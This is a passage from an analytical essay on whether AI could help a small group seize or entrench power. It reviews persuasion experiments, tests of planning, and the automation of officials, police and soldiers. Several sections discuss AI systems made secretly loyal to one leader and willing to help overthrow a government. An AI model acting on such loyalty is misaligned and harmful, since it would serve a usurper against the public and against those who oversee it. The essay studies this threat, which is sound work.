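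Speed seems to matter because it lets AI make more claims, about 37 per conversation at full speed and 12 when slowed. The number of claims predicted how far opinions moved whether or not the claims were accurate, and participants seemed largely unable to tell which were. AI's lead therefore depends on people reading long replies for a quarter of an hour. A commander deciding whether to join a coup may have only a short phone call. AI might do as well as a champion debater in that call, but this experiment gives no reason to expect it to do better.

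In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to AI or to one of 18 fundraisers from a firm that had collected for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control chat, the fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and AI by 21.3 pence.

### Opinions, actions and votes

AI that is good at changing opinions isn't necessarily good at getting people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their name and email address. AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But the models and instructions that changed opinions most did not win the most signatures. Packing the conversation with facts about the issue was among the best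 ways to change opinions but the worst of eight ways to get signatures, though it still raised the share who signed by 16.2 points.

AI changed opinions mostly among people who disagreed with the petition, and won signatures mostly among people who already sympathised. Sympathisers may matter more to a leader who wants a crowd outside parliament, because he needs to mobilise supporters more than he needs to convert opponents. But signing a petition takes a minute and carries little risk, so these results are weak evidence that AI could get people to join a banned march.

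In the best-known experiment on votes, published in *Nature* in 2025, Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans talk to an AI model supporting either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 presidential election (Vargiu and Nai, 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*). The conversations moved support for the candidate by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale. Political advertising, by a realistic estimate, shifts vote choice by less than one percentage point. The effects of AI were larger in the Canadian and Polish elections of 2025, according to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*. In Massachusetts, AI moved opinion on a proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs by more than ten points, perhaps because few people had firm views on it.

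Some participants also said they would vote differently: one in 21 for the pro-Harris model and one in 35 for the pro-Trump model, according to Futurism. The models were also supposed to make supporters more likely to vote and opponents less likely, but Gizmodo's *Chatbots show promise in swaying voters, researchers find* reports that they largely failed. The petition results may have been different because people could sign as soon as the conversation ended, while voting meant going out on another day.

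In a study closer to a real vote, Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave California voters a chatbot that answered questions about the state's November 2024 referendums. It improved their knowledge but had no clear effect on whether or how they said they voted. The chatbot was built to inform and took no side, so the result doesn't show that one built to persuade would also fail to change votes. Neither study checked people's answers against official voting records.

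### Whether the best model persuades much better

If only the newest models were persuasive, a small group with exclusive access to one would have a large advantage over its opponents. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025; later published in *Science*) tested that premise with 19 models, 707 political issues and 76,977 responses from British adults.

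Using ten times as much computing power to train a model increased its persuasive effect by about 1.6 percentage points. How developers trained the model afterwards could matter more, since two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points. Giving models personal information about the participant added less than half a point on average, which offers little support for the common fear of propaganda tailored to each voter.

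The researchers also trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would be most persuasive, and used its choice at each turn. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, which matched one version of GPT-4o. They estimated that a system combining the best methods would move opinion by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average system they tested, and that about 30% of the combined system's claims would be inaccurate.

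On this evidence, exclusive access to the best model gives less of an advantage in persuasion than in hacking, where the newest models broke into a hardened network that an older model never breached. Opponents with a modest model could argue nearly as well as plotters with the best one. But the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer training methods could have widened the gap.

### How quickly the effects fade

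Several teams contacted participants again weeks or months later. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which chatbots were about as persuasive as videos of human advocates and campaign advertisements. The table includes only the first experiment, because the researchers did not contact the second experiment's participants again.

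| Study | Outcome | Effect straight after | Effect later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Opinions on British policies | About 9 points on average across all systems | 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect left after one month |
| Lin and colleagues, in Vargiu and Nai | Support for a US presidential candidate | 2–3 points | About a third left after one month |
| Chen and colleagues, 2025 | Support for cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants | About 13 points | About 5 points after five weeks |
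| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Opinions on British policies | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after five to ten months |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Donations from a £1 bonus | 21.3 pence | No detectable effect after about four and a half months |

A small part of the effect on opinions seems to last. The 2026 experiments found that about 14% of the effect remained after a median of ten months. If the effect had shrunk to 40% of its size each month, only about 0.01% would have remained after ten months. The comparison is rough because the studies used different models and issues.

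The fading of persuasion's effects is more of an obstacle to entrenchment than to seizure. Plotters may need officers to believe something for only one night, and a party can hold its conversations with voters in the last week of a campaign. A ruler who wants the public to accept him for decades has to keep persuading people, though fading is less of an obstacle if he controls a chatbot that they use every day.

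### Reaching people who have other things to do

Participants in these experiments had agreed to take part, usually for money. Chen and colleagues tested how hard it is to start such conversations elsewhere. They advertised a chatbot on Meta's platforms and offered $1 to anyone who talked to it. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, 73 (less than 1%) sent the chatbot at least two messages. At that rate, an advertisement seen by 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and persuade about 57,000 people.

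They nonetheless estimated that chatbots cost less, at $48 to $74 per person persuaded, compared with $100 for video advertisements. That result depends heavily on one assumption. They asked 12 experts how much of an advertisement's effect in a survey would survive in the real world. The median answer was 14% and the lowest was 1%. To be conservative they used 1% for advertisements, but they assumed that chatbots would keep their full effect. An advertisement costs about 5 cents per viewing, and its lasting effect in the survey was about 5 percentage points. With the median answer, the cost is

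$0.05 / (0.05 × 0.14) ≈ $7 per person persuaded.

Advertisements would then be far cheaper than chatbots, even if chatbots kept their full effect outside the survey. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overstated how well chatbots work.

People who already have an audience don't need advertising to reach it. Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. Hackenburg and colleagues warn in their 2026 study of expert persuaders that the companies behind these chatbots could tilt political contests by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Reaching enough people is therefore a serious obstacle for a few conspiring officers, but much less so for the head of an AI company or a president who can pressure such a company.

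Rival messages are another obstacle. Vargiu and Nai point out that real voters hear many competing messages and can ignore any of them. In none of these experiments did two AI models argue opposite sides to the same person. A simple calculation shows why reach could matter more than skill. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each side's AI moves everyone it reaches by 5 points and that opposing effects cancel out. If the government reaches 40% of voters and the opposition 10%, public opinion moves towards the government by

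5 × 0.40 − 5 × 0.10 = 1.5 points.

If the opposition's AI became twice as persuasive, the government would still gain 1 point. Governments that can block websites or put their own chatbot in public services have an advantage in mass persuasion, so it may help a sitting ruler more than a challenger, and it fits an executive coup better than a military one.

### Persuading an officer

In Singh's account, a military coup depends much more on what officers expect of one another than on public opinion. No experiment described here tested such expectations. Participants judged whether a policy was a good idea, whereas an officer has to judge whether the brigade across the city has joined the plot. He could go to prison or die if he guesses wrong, and he may know the brigade's commander and be able to call him. The participants had little reason to check what the AI told them, so the results probably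 overstate how easily it could fool an officer.

A modest shift could still be enough to change a commander's decision. In the earlier example, a commander joined the coup once he thought his colleague was more than two-thirds likely to back it. Suppose AI could raise his estimate by 13 percentage points, about as much as it moved policy opinions. That is a generous assumption, since estimates of what a colleague will do may be much harder or easier to move. A commander who starts at 50% reaches 63% and stays loyal, but one who starts at 55% reaches 68% and joins. Others may then hear that he joined and raise their own estimates.

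Plotters would also have tools that the AI didn't have in the experiments, such as forged orders or a hacked communications system. The persuader in the experiments was also always a stranger. If AI drafted messages for a general the officers already trusted, much of the persuasive force would come from the general.

### What tests of planning measure

In the AXRP interview, host Daniel Filan asked Davidson to what extent AI already seemed to have the capability needed for a coup. Davidson said that recent studies of persuasion had surprised him. He recalled one in which AI posted arguments on Reddit and ranked in roughly the top 1% of commenters. He was speaking from memory, and Filan thought the study would never be published because it had broken the forum's rules. The later experiments against debaters are much better evidence, and they support his point about persuasion.

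Davidson was more doubtful about strategic planning. AI learns from huge numbers of conversations that show what persuades people. To learn strategy the same way, it would need many examples of someone acting in a complicated political system and what happened as a result. History books contain such examples, but their lessons are much less direct. He said developers might build special training for strategy, but he expected the skill to come later than coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer.

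No public test measures how well AI plans a political struggle. METR's time horizons are the best-known measure of performance on longer tasks, but they mostly cover software and related technical fields. METR estimates the length of task that a model completes 50% of the time, and the length it completes 80% of the time. The 80% horizon is shorter, and a better guide to plans with several steps. If a plan has five independent steps that must all succeed, it works about 33% of the time when each step is at the 80% horizon, and about 3% of the time when each is at the 50% horizon.

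The best models have outgrown METR's tasks, as they have AISI's hacking tasks. In May 2026 METR put the 50% horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. If a test contains only six very long tasks, a model that can do 61% of such tasks has about a 5% chance of completing all six. A perfect score could therefore come from a model whose 80% horizon is much shorter than the score suggests.

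Even a precisely measured time horizon of several weeks would be weak evidence that a model could carry out a coup. It would show that the model can keep a long project on course, which plotters need to do. But the people a coup depends on can change sides partway through, and a failed coup usually can't be rerun the next day like a failed test.

Forecasting tournaments test political judgement more directly. Forecasters give probabilities for future events, and the organisers compare them with what happens. A common measure is the Brier score, the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If a country has a 1% chance of a coup each year, someone who always answers 1% can expect a score of about 0.0099, which is close to perfect, without knowing anything about how coups work.

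A forecasting tournament with many close calls would reveal more, but its forecasters would still be predicting events they don't influence. A plotter has to predict what would happen if he arrested the army chief tonight and what would happen if he waited a week. No one can check more than one of those forecasts. Good forecasting is probably necessary for good political strategy, but it is not sufficient.

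Strategy games do make players act and face opponents. In 2022 Meta's Cicero, which combined a language model with a planning system, played 40 online games of Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and often break them. It scored more than twice the human average, which showed that AI can combine talking and planning against people who are trying to win. But Diplomacy has fixed rules and moves that everybody sees, and AI can practise it any number of times. It also has seven known players, whereas someone planning a coup may not know who the players are until they act.

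War games can include more of this uncertainty, because human umpires often decide what each move leads to. But a plan can then succeed because the umpires find it convincing, so the game is again testing persuasion. If the game replays a real crisis, the AI's training data may also include how it ended.

### Strategic usefulness and loyalty

Filan suggested tracking two "progress bars" for AI-enabled coups, one for how useful AI is for strategic manoeuvring and one for how loyal a leader can make it, ideally to him alone and without others knowing. Filan thought it would also matter whether all the AI systems shared that loyalty, since systems that varied as much as people do would be harder to use. Davidson replied that loyalty from a tenth of them could be enough if the rest did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

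The persuasion experiments test how well models can persuade, and they provide very little evidence about whether models would help someone seize power. The models argued for whichever side the researchers chose, but arguing for a policy or a candidate is legal. An instruction to help overthrow a government would be a much harder test of their loyalty.

Davidson thinks a president could carry out a coup with loyal military robots and no help from AI strategists, because the strategy would be obvious. He is much less sure that exclusive access to a brilliant AI strategist would be enough without loyal AI in the armed forces or government. If he is right, AI's weakness at planning would delay the routes to power that rely on deceiving or outmanoeuvring people, but not the route that relies on robots.

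### Results that would settle the dispute

A field trial that measured real votes would be the most useful next step. Ballots are secret, so researchers would have to offer the chatbot in some voting districts and not in others, then compare the official results. Suppose that district results normally vary by 3 points for other reasons (the standard deviation) and that the chatbot shifts the result by half a point. For an 80% chance of detecting the shift at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

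2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 3² / 0.5² ≈ 565 districts.

If the chatbot reached only 1% of voters and moved each by 5 points, the shift would be 0.05 points and the trial would need about 56,000 districts in each group. That would be nearly impossible to run, but a chatbot with so small an effect would also be unlikely to decide any but the closest election. Researchers would need to choose a low-stakes local question, since a trial on a national election could amount to interference. They could have a second chatbot argue the other side in some districts, and repeat the trial at the next vote to see whether the effect had lasted.

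A laboratory experiment could get closer to the choice officers face. Groups of people would play a coordination game for real money, choosing between two sides. An AI model would try to move them to the side most of them liked less by telling each player that the others had already switched. In some groups, the players could call one another to check. If the AI succeeded only in groups that couldn't, plotters would need to cut off officers' communications as well as send them forged messages.

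The best test of planning would use political disputes too recent to be in the models' training data. Teams of novices and teams of experienced organisers would compete, some with AI and some without. Other people would play officials and officers who could refuse, leak or change sides. If AI helped only the weaker teams, it would be just a useful adviser. If novices with AI regularly beat experts without it, political planning would have reached the first stage of arrival, being shown in tests, and a small group would no longer need an experienced strategist.

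## How far AI can replace officials and police

Even plotters with a brilliant AI strategist would have to govern the country after seizing it. Officials process cases by collecting forms, checking records and drafting letters. They also decide whether to grant a pension, audit a company or charge a suspect. Police do both kinds of work, as well as physical tasks such as arresting people, blocking roads and clearing squares. A ruler could do without officials and police only if AI did all of this work and kept doing it after they had walked out.

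### Processing cases and deciding them

Most of the AI described here helps officials process cases. In May 2026 the government of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) launched its first AI agents, systems that take a series of actions toward a goal with limited supervision. According to The National's *UAE launches first batch of AI agents to aid tax audits* (2026), one verifies data for tax audits, another supports the state's purchasing teams, and a third finds information for staff who answer the public. The fourth manages IT services and helps technicians fix faults.

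Richelle Gibson, a deputy director at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, told a conference that the department uses AI automation for repetitive tasks such as issuing health benefits. "We make decisions on simple things within hours," she said, according to FedScoop. The department could work that quickly even if a person approved every decision.

AI mostly advises officials on harder decisions rather than making them. The National's *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces AI curriculum for all schools in UAE* (2026) describes 32 AI assistants that study policies, draft laws and give ministers recommendations. In 2025, Albania appointed a virtual minister, Diella, to deal with corruption, but an IT specialist quoted in Savage Minds' *Ready or Not, AI Government is Already Here* calls it "just a chatbot, not an autonomous system". In China's courts, software shows judges similar past rulings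 and recommends an outcome, but the judges make the ruling.

Requiring a person's approval can be a weak safeguard. An official who has to review 200 recommendations in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each, and will probably accept most of them without much thought. But he can refuse when he notices something he considers illegal, so the ruler still needs his cooperation.

How accurate AI must be before it decides alone is partly a political choice. Asked about virtual ministers, a senior Kazakh official named Konyashkin said governments could perhaps begin discussing a transfer of some powers once AI was right in 95–97% of cases, according to The Times of Central Asia. He said that for now it would only assist. At that accuracy, an office that decides a million cases a year would still make 30,000 to 50,000 wrong decisions. Judging whether AI would do worse than the officials it replaced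 would also require knowing their error rate.

The accuracy a ruler needs from AI may depend on the task. Wrongly stopping thousands of pensions would anger people who had no quarrel with him, much as China's health codes did. Mistakes would matter little if he wanted to harass 50 opponents with tax audits, but a few loyal auditors could do that without AI. Automated decisions would help him most with routine work on a huge scale, such as collecting taxes and paying soldiers, which has to continue even if officials strike.

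### The Emirati plan for half of government

The UAE has the most ambitious plan for automating such work. On 23 April 2026 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, announced that half of government sectors and services would move to AI agents within two years "for autonomous execution and decision-making". He said AI could already carry out a series of actions without human intervention, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*.

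Apart from the first four agents, most of what followed was preparation. In May the cabinet chose the services for the first phase and approved training for 80,000 federal employees, according to the state news agency WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves roles, responsibilities framework* (2026). In August more than 100 officials attended a workshop to start the strategy and policy part of the project. The official Huda Al Hashimi summarized the approach as "Human leads, AI enables", according to ANI's *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026).

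The cabinet approved the overall strategy only on 25 November, seven months into the two years. It also approved a shared platform where ministries can build and run agents, and reviewed plans for Mira, an assistant the public will be able to use from March 2027. *UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan, 2026) reports that 17 AI partners joined the platform two days later.

By then the official wording had become more cautious. WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026) reports a target of moving half of operations, services and procedures to "models supported by Agentic AI". Mohammad Al Gergawi, the minister in charge, has said that agentic AI "does not replace people", according to Zawya's *UAE's new government work model to deploy Agentic AI in public services*. He would have reason to say so even if he planned cuts, because he needs staff to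 cooperate in the meantime. But training 80,000 employees suggests that the government expects to keep them.

The strategy also aims to halve the time government operations take and to improve the quality and accuracy of government work by 90%. If that means removing 90% of errors, an office that gets one case in ten wrong would get one in a hundred wrong. These targets don't show how accurate the agents are now.

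Meeting the main target in 2028 would not prove that AI had replaced anybody. The government will judge ministers partly on how fast they adopt the technology, so they have a reason to count generously. Suppose a ministry has 100 equally large procedures and adds an agent to 50 of them, and each agent does 30% of the work in its procedure. The ministry can report that it has converted 50% of its procedures, while AI does 15% of the work across all 100.

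In April 2025 Maksut Shadaev, Russia's minister for digital development, told a technology forum that AI could "certainly replace half of public servants, possibly even more", in the translation by RT's *AI can replace half of Russia’s civil servants*. He made an exception for doctors and teachers, as www1.ru's *Artificial intelligence can reduce the number of officials in Russia by 50%* (2025) also reports. His figure was an opinion, not a count of jobs that AI had taken over.

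Interfax's *Half of business processes in Russian construction, housing, communal services* (2026) reports that a deputy construction minister set a more definite goal in August 2026. By 2030, he said, AI tools must underpin half of the business processes in construction, housing and communal services, so that "every second action will involve algorithms". The ministry could meet that goal without replacing any officials, because an official who asks a chatbot to check a form has also involved an algorithm.

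### What happened when an American agency lost its staff

The US General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal buildings and much federal purchasing, is a better test because it lost many employees while adopting AI. Its Public Buildings Service shrank by about 45%, from almost 5,700 employees in September 2024 to just over 3,100 in November 2025. *Federal Real Property* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, found that officials did no workforce planning before the cuts.

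The US General Services Administration (GSA) aimed to save a million hours of work by automating, dropping or simplifying tasks. In April 2026 its deputy administrator, Michael Lynch, said it had "identified" about 400,000 hours. He said the aim was to "not replace people" but move them to more valuable work, and that the smaller workforce had not slowed operations, according to Washington Technology's *GSA No. 2 talks ‘million hours challenge,’ scaling agency AI efforts* (2026). By June he said automation had "been able to unlock" about 400,000 hours, and he cited another 500,000 from tasks that employees had proposed to drop or simplify. About 70% of staff regularly used AI, up from 15% in early 2025, according to Nextgov/FCW's *GSA’s AI adoption is driving significant time savings, officials say* (2026).

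Those are the agency's own figures, and they are small beside the cuts. A full-time employee works about 2,080 hours a year before holidays, so if the savings recur every year, automation saves the equivalent of

400,000 / 2,080 ≈ 190 employees.

GSA's buildings service alone lost about 2,600 staff. Automation across all of GSA would make up for about 7% of that lost labour, or about 17% including the dropped and simplified tasks.

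The auditors examined the reorganisation, including whether the work was getting done, but not the AI. The service continued to operate, though other agencies that occupy its buildings reported delays and worried about its capacity. Software that drafts contracts does not reduce the travel needed to inspect surplus property before a sale. Facilities Dive reports that the team that disposes of this property fell from 75 people to 48, and that those who remained had to travel further to inspect sites.

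By August 2026 the service was hiring again. It had advertised 142 vacancies in a single notice, and an official said GSA had approved a few hundred hires. One employee said the service had lost nearly half its workforce "but retained 100% of the work", according to Government Executive's *GSA looks to ‘meaningfully increase’ hiring to replenish its workforce* (2026).

This is strong evidence that AI had not replaced the people who left, but weaker evidence about what AI could do, because managers made the cuts first and never designed a system to take over the jobs. But a ruler whose officials resigned in protest would have had no chance to plan either. He might also get less help from those who stayed, whereas GSA's remaining staff were willing to take on the extra work.

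Such claims can be hard to check. The US Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal employment, has proposed using AI to help offset its own staff cuts. MeriTalk reports that the Government Accountability Office could not fully assess the effects of the personnel office's reorganisation because that office declined to hand over documents.

### Drones that answer emergency calls

Police forces have also turned to automation when short of staff. About 1,500 American police departments use drones, according to a count by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, cited in Police1's *How Dunwoody Police use drones to speed response and improve officer safety*. A growing number launch them from rooftop docks to respond to emergency calls. In Fairfax County, Virginia, drones took 83 seconds on average to arrive and reached the scene first in 71 of their first 100 missions.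 AI steers them around trees and buildings, and a human operator takes over when they arrive, according to WTOP News' *‘2026 difference maker’* (2026).

People also usually choose which calls the drones fly to. In Dallas, police officers monitor incoming calls and decide when to launch, as Police1's *Inside Dallas PD's Drone as First Responder program* explains. Two pilots do the same in Denver, according to CBS News' *Pilot program using drones helps Denver police respond to emergency calls*. In New York, drones fly on their own to some priority calls, but they stream video to officers who are also on their way.

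The drones save officers some journeys. In Fresno, California, officers didn't have to go to about 20% of the first 275 calls with a drone, according to Fenley in *Calif. PD unveils new DFR unit*. Cincinnati's police gave a figure of 21% at a session sponsored by the drone maker Skydio. Police1's *The hidden return on DFR* includes examples of such calls, in which crashed cars had already driven away or somebody had removed an obstacle from the road.

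These were calls where an officer would have found little or nothing to do. The Fresno figure covers only the calls that drones attended, so the saving across all police work is smaller. Cincinnati moved officers from patrol to fly the drones, which cancels some of the saving. Staffing could fall further if each pilot handled several drones at once, as trained pilots in Fresno can.

Brandon Henderson, a defence lawyer who challenges police technology in court, points out that a drone "cannot make an arrest, secure a scene, or put hands on a patient". In *Called 911?*, Fernández also describes a search for a missing boy in St Louis. Drones checked places he was known to visit, which freed officers to look elsewhere, and an officer on the ground found him.

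### Patrol robots and remote riot control

Robots on the ground can do a little more. Tokson reports that semi-autonomous police robots work without human input most of the time. New York has tried a model with cameras and microphones that about a dozen other American police departments use. Some robots can knock suspects over or immobilise them with a net, but someone still has to take the suspect away.

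The share of time a robot works alone is a poor measure of whether it replaces an officer. A robot that patrols alone for 95% of its shift may still need a person for the 5% in which it confronts someone. Tokson argues that the law should never let police robots use deadly force to defend themselves, and that it should require human operators to direct such force in most cases where robots defend other people.

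Automation would matter most to a ruler in riot control. In *Autonomous weapons and incentives for oppression* (2016), an article on the international politics blog Duck of Minerva, Roff starts from a theory that leaders survive by rewarding a "winning coalition", the supporters they can't do without. She argues that a ruler who could automate oppression would no longer have to pay people to carry it out, and could frighten his supporters instead of rewarding them. She accepts that rulers have always needed institutions full of people, but replies that nobody has yet seen a system of oppression that works without people.

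A reader's comment on the Duck of Minerva article describes a less distant possibility, in which riot control robots still need a lot of remote human supervision. The operators could be fewer than the police they replaced, and digital records would let the ruler watch them more closely. The operators could also work in a few central places, where a small number of armed loyalists could control many unarmed operators.

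Robots could greatly reduce the number of loyal people a ruler needs well before they replace everyone. Suppose, using invented numbers, that holding a square takes either 1,000 riot police or 1,000 robots with one operator for every four. With the robots, the ruler needs 250 operators and perhaps 20 armed guards to stand behind them. The operators only have to fear the guards, so he needs real loyalty from just those 20 people.

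Distance may also weaken the appeals that sometimes stop soldiers. The South Korean soldier who backed down in 2024 was face to face with the woman who grabbed his rifle and asked whether he was ashamed. A crowd can't confront a remote operator that way. The commenter adds that robots could give protesters fewer powerful symbols, because forces that worry less about protecting officers can rely more on non-lethal weapons.

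The arrangement has weaknesses that a line of riot police does not. A power cut, a jammed signal or an attack on one building could stop all 1,000 robots. People have to transport, charge and repair them, possibly within reach of the crowd. An operator who doesn't want to hurt anyone can steer badly and blame the connection, though the records would make this harder to do repeatedly. The comment describes a thought experiment, not a trial.

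### A police force of 10,000

The same arithmetic can be applied to a whole force. Suppose that 60% of the work of a 10,000-strong force is desk work and watching, such as writing reports and monitoring cameras, and 40% is physical. Each person does only one kind. If AI takes over 90% of the desk and watching work, the number of people left is

10,000 × (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4) = 600 + 4,000 = 4,600.

The police force has shrunk by more than half but kept every officer who arrests people or faces a crowd. These officers now make up 87% of the force, up from 40%. Their refusal to use force matters most because it can end a crackdown, whereas a clerk's refusal to file reports only slows it.

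| Desk and watching work automated | Physical work automated | People left |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 10,000 |
| 90% | None | 4,600 |
| All | None | 4,000 |
| 90% | 20% | 3,800 |
| 90% | 75% | 1,600 |

Automating the remaining desk work reduces the number of people needed by only another 600. In the fourth row, machines cut all physical work by about as much as Fresno's drones cut visits to the calls they attended. This assumption is generous, because those calls needed no force. In the last row, one operator runs four robots and each robot replaces one officer, which would require machines far more capable than today's patrol robots.

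The ruler still gains from having fewer people to keep loyal. If the AI cost nothing, the old wage bill would pay each of the remaining 4,600 about 2.2 times as much. Instead of cutting staff, he might send the clerks it replaced out on patrol, which would give him more force but also more people who could refuse to use it.

Real police forces may not shrink as simply as in this example, because AI can also shift recruitment towards desk work, as it seems to have done in Chinese police departments. Still, the example suggests that a smaller, better-paid police force could exist years before one without people.

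### Signs that replacement has arrived

A strike would be the clearest test of whether AI can replace officials. If the staff of a tax office walked out for a month and assessments, refunds and audits continued at the usual rate, AI would have reached the fourth stage of arrival there, able to run without the people it replaces. A government could simulate a strike by sending a department home for a few weeks and publishing what happened to the backlog. It would have to give no warning, so that staff couldn't clear the difficult cases beforehand, and also send home the contractors who maintain the software.

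Although staff numbers are easier to collect, they are also easier to misread. A lasting fall would suggest that AI had replaced staff if delays did not grow and the agency did not hire contractors to do the same work. The cuts at GSA's buildings service would not qualify, because it was rehiring within about a year.

For decisions, the figure to look for is the share that take effect without anyone's approval, including refusals and penalties. An outside auditor could check their accuracy with a fairly small sample. If AI made mistakes in 1% of cases, the chance of finding none in 300 randomly chosen decisions would be 0.99^300 ≈ 5%. Finding no mistakes in those 300 would therefore be good evidence that the error rate was below 1%, as long as the auditor could recognise a wrong decision. Politically sensitive cases would need a separate sample, because they might be too rare to appear among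 the 300.

The first evidence that AI could replace police would be arrests made and crowds dispersed with no officer at the scene. The next would be a fall in the number of human operators per robot. One person running 100 robots would be much closer to replacement than 100 people running one each, even if the robots were identical. Full replacement would require the robots to work without any operator.

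## How far AI can replace soldiers

A ruler whose police refuse to clear protesters from a square can still call in the army, but the army can also remove the ruler. Machines that replaced soldiers would have to find and strike targets, hold ground, control crowds, and keep themselves supplied and repaired. In the war between Russia and Ukraine, machines already do much of the finding and striking, though people pilot most of them, and machines do far less of the other work.

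### Finding and striking targets

The US military finds targets with the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that shows satellite images, drone video and other intelligence on one screen. AI marks possible targets, the software helps staff match them with weapons, and people approve each strike.

Emelia Probasco's CSET report *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024) describes an American army corps that used Maven in exercises. About 20 people worked roughly as efficiently as the targeting staff of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, who numbered more than 2,000. The comparison is rough, because an exercise is easier than a war, and it leaves out the pilots and gunners who carry out the strikes. Even so, AI that only assisted the targeting staff left very few of them who could refuse to take part.

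The Pentagon expects to go further. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. The new text says that a person currently initiates each action. It also describes future systems in which AI would initiate actions while people monitor them, and adds that the speed of future wars "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official said that its AI doesn't select or strike targets by itself.

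In Ukraine, drones cause an estimated 70% of Russian casualties, according to The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026). Pilots fly most of the small attack drones using video from an onboard camera. On some models, the pilot picks a target and software steers the last stretch, so the drone can still hit if its signal is jammed. Kateryna Bondar (2025), in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, reports that this guidance raises the share of drones that hit from 10–20% to 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, an army needs about 1.3 drones per hit instead of 6.7, so the same pilots can hit about five times as many targets, though they still choose them.

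Weapons that people only supervise, or simply launch, have existed for decades. The Phalanx gun on American warships can track and shoot down incoming missiles on its own while sailors watch. Israel's Harpy drone searches an area for enemy radar and dives into it without anyone approving the particular target. Both work because the target is easy to recognise. A radar reveals its position by transmitting, but an officer who has joined a plot looks the same as one who hasn't. This kind of autonomy is therefore much more useful in a war against another army than in a struggle over who governs.

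### Holding ground

Controlling a building takes more than striking it from the air. In July 2025 Ukraine's Third Assault Brigade said it had taken a Russian position and captured soldiers using only remotely controlled drones and ground robots. It later said that a robot with a machine gun had held a position for about six weeks, going back regularly for ammunition and maintenance. The brigade has an interest in advertising its successes, so these claims deserve some caution. If they are true, remotely operated robots can hold some ground against a capable enemy. That would put this capability at the second stage of arrival, where it is dependable against opponents.

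A trench in open country is unusually easy for a robot to guard, because the robot can treat almost anyone who approaches as an enemy. A robot guarding a television station for coup plotters has to let the engineers in and keep out soldiers loyal to the government, some of whom may wear the same uniform as the plotters. It also has to climb stairs and open doors, which most armed ground robots can't do.

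Humanoid robots might be able to climb stairs, and they could use rifles and vehicles designed for people. The American start-up Foundation is developing one, called Phantom, for military and industrial work. These robots are still prototypes. They run for a few hours on a charge, and people often guide them through difficult tasks. Holding a building against armed soldiers would be much harder than walking through one in a demonstration.

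### Crowds, supplies and repairs

Attack drones are of little use against a crowd unless the ruler is willing to commit a massacre. To make people go home, a force must be able to threaten, push, arrest and stop. In 2018 Israeli forces used drones to drop tear gas on protesters at the Gaza border, but people flew the drones and soldiers stood behind the fence.

Ukrainian ground robots spend much of their time carrying supplies to the front and wounded soldiers away from it. Operators steer them, and other soldiers load, charge and repair them. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that the US Army has ordered faster fielding of autonomous artillery, combat vehicles and supply boats by the 2028 fiscal year, but the list doesn't include machines that repair other machines.

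Repair matters much more for keeping power than for seizing it. For illustration, suppose each robot has a 1% chance of breaking down on any day. A force of 3,000 would lose about 60 robots during a two-day coup, too few to matter. After a year without repairs, only 0.99^365 ≈ 2.6% of the robots would still work. A ruler with a million robots would have to repair about 10,000 a day. If each repair took four hours, he would need 5,000 technicians working eight-hour shifts every day, and they could go on strike.

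| Task | Most advanced use in late 2026 | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Find targets | Maven and similar software | Approve each strike |
| Strike targets | Attack drones in Ukraine | Pilot them, or pick the target before software takes over |
| Strike missiles and radars | Phalanx, Harpy | Supervise Phalanx in automatic mode; launch Harpy |
| Hold ground | Armed ground robots in Ukraine | Steer and fire them remotely |
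| Control crowds | Drones that drop tear gas | Pilot them, with soldiers nearby |
| Carry supplies | Ground robots in Ukraine | Steer and load them |
| Repair machines | Some diagnostic software | Do the repairs |

Only the two weapons in the third row work without a person choosing each target, and neither could occupy a building. Drones under human control have reached the third stage, deployment at scale. They have changed how armies fight, but armies still need loyal soldiers. None of these systems has reached the fourth stage, where a system can run without the people it replaces.

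### What the Pentagon wants to buy

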